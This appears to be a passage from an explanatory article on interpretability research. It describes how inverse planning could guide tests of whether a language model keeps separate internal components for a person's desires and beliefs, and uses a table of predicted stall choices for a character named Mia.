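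Interpretability researchers could use this to decide what to look for and to predict what should happen when they change it. If a model plans on Mia's behalf, it should have one component for what she wants and another for what she believes, and the two should combine as follows.

| Mia wants | She believes the near stall sells | She believes the far stall sells | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
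| Coffee | tea | coffee | Far |
| Coffee | coffee | tea | Near |
| Tea | tea | coffee | Near |
| Tea | coffee | tea | Far |

Changing either the component for Mia's desire or the one for her belief alone should reverse the prediction, while changing both should leave it as it was. A model that had merely linked "coffee" with the far stall would be unlikely to behave this way. Changing the belief component should also affect what the model infers about Mia's desires when it is told where she went. This would test whether the network uses the same information for both prediction and explanation.

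Inverse planning is appealing because it specifies the parts and how they interact before researchers examine the model's internal activity. It also gives probabilities, so researchers can check whether a small change in what Mia believes has a suitably small effect. The algorithm in the lookback experiments was similarly precise, but it covered only how a belief is retrieved, not how beliefs lead to action.

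Hu and colleagues deliberately leave open whether inverse planning is the right account of human reasoning. A model without these components would fail as an inverse planner, but it could still reason about Mia by simulation or from visible cues, as people might.
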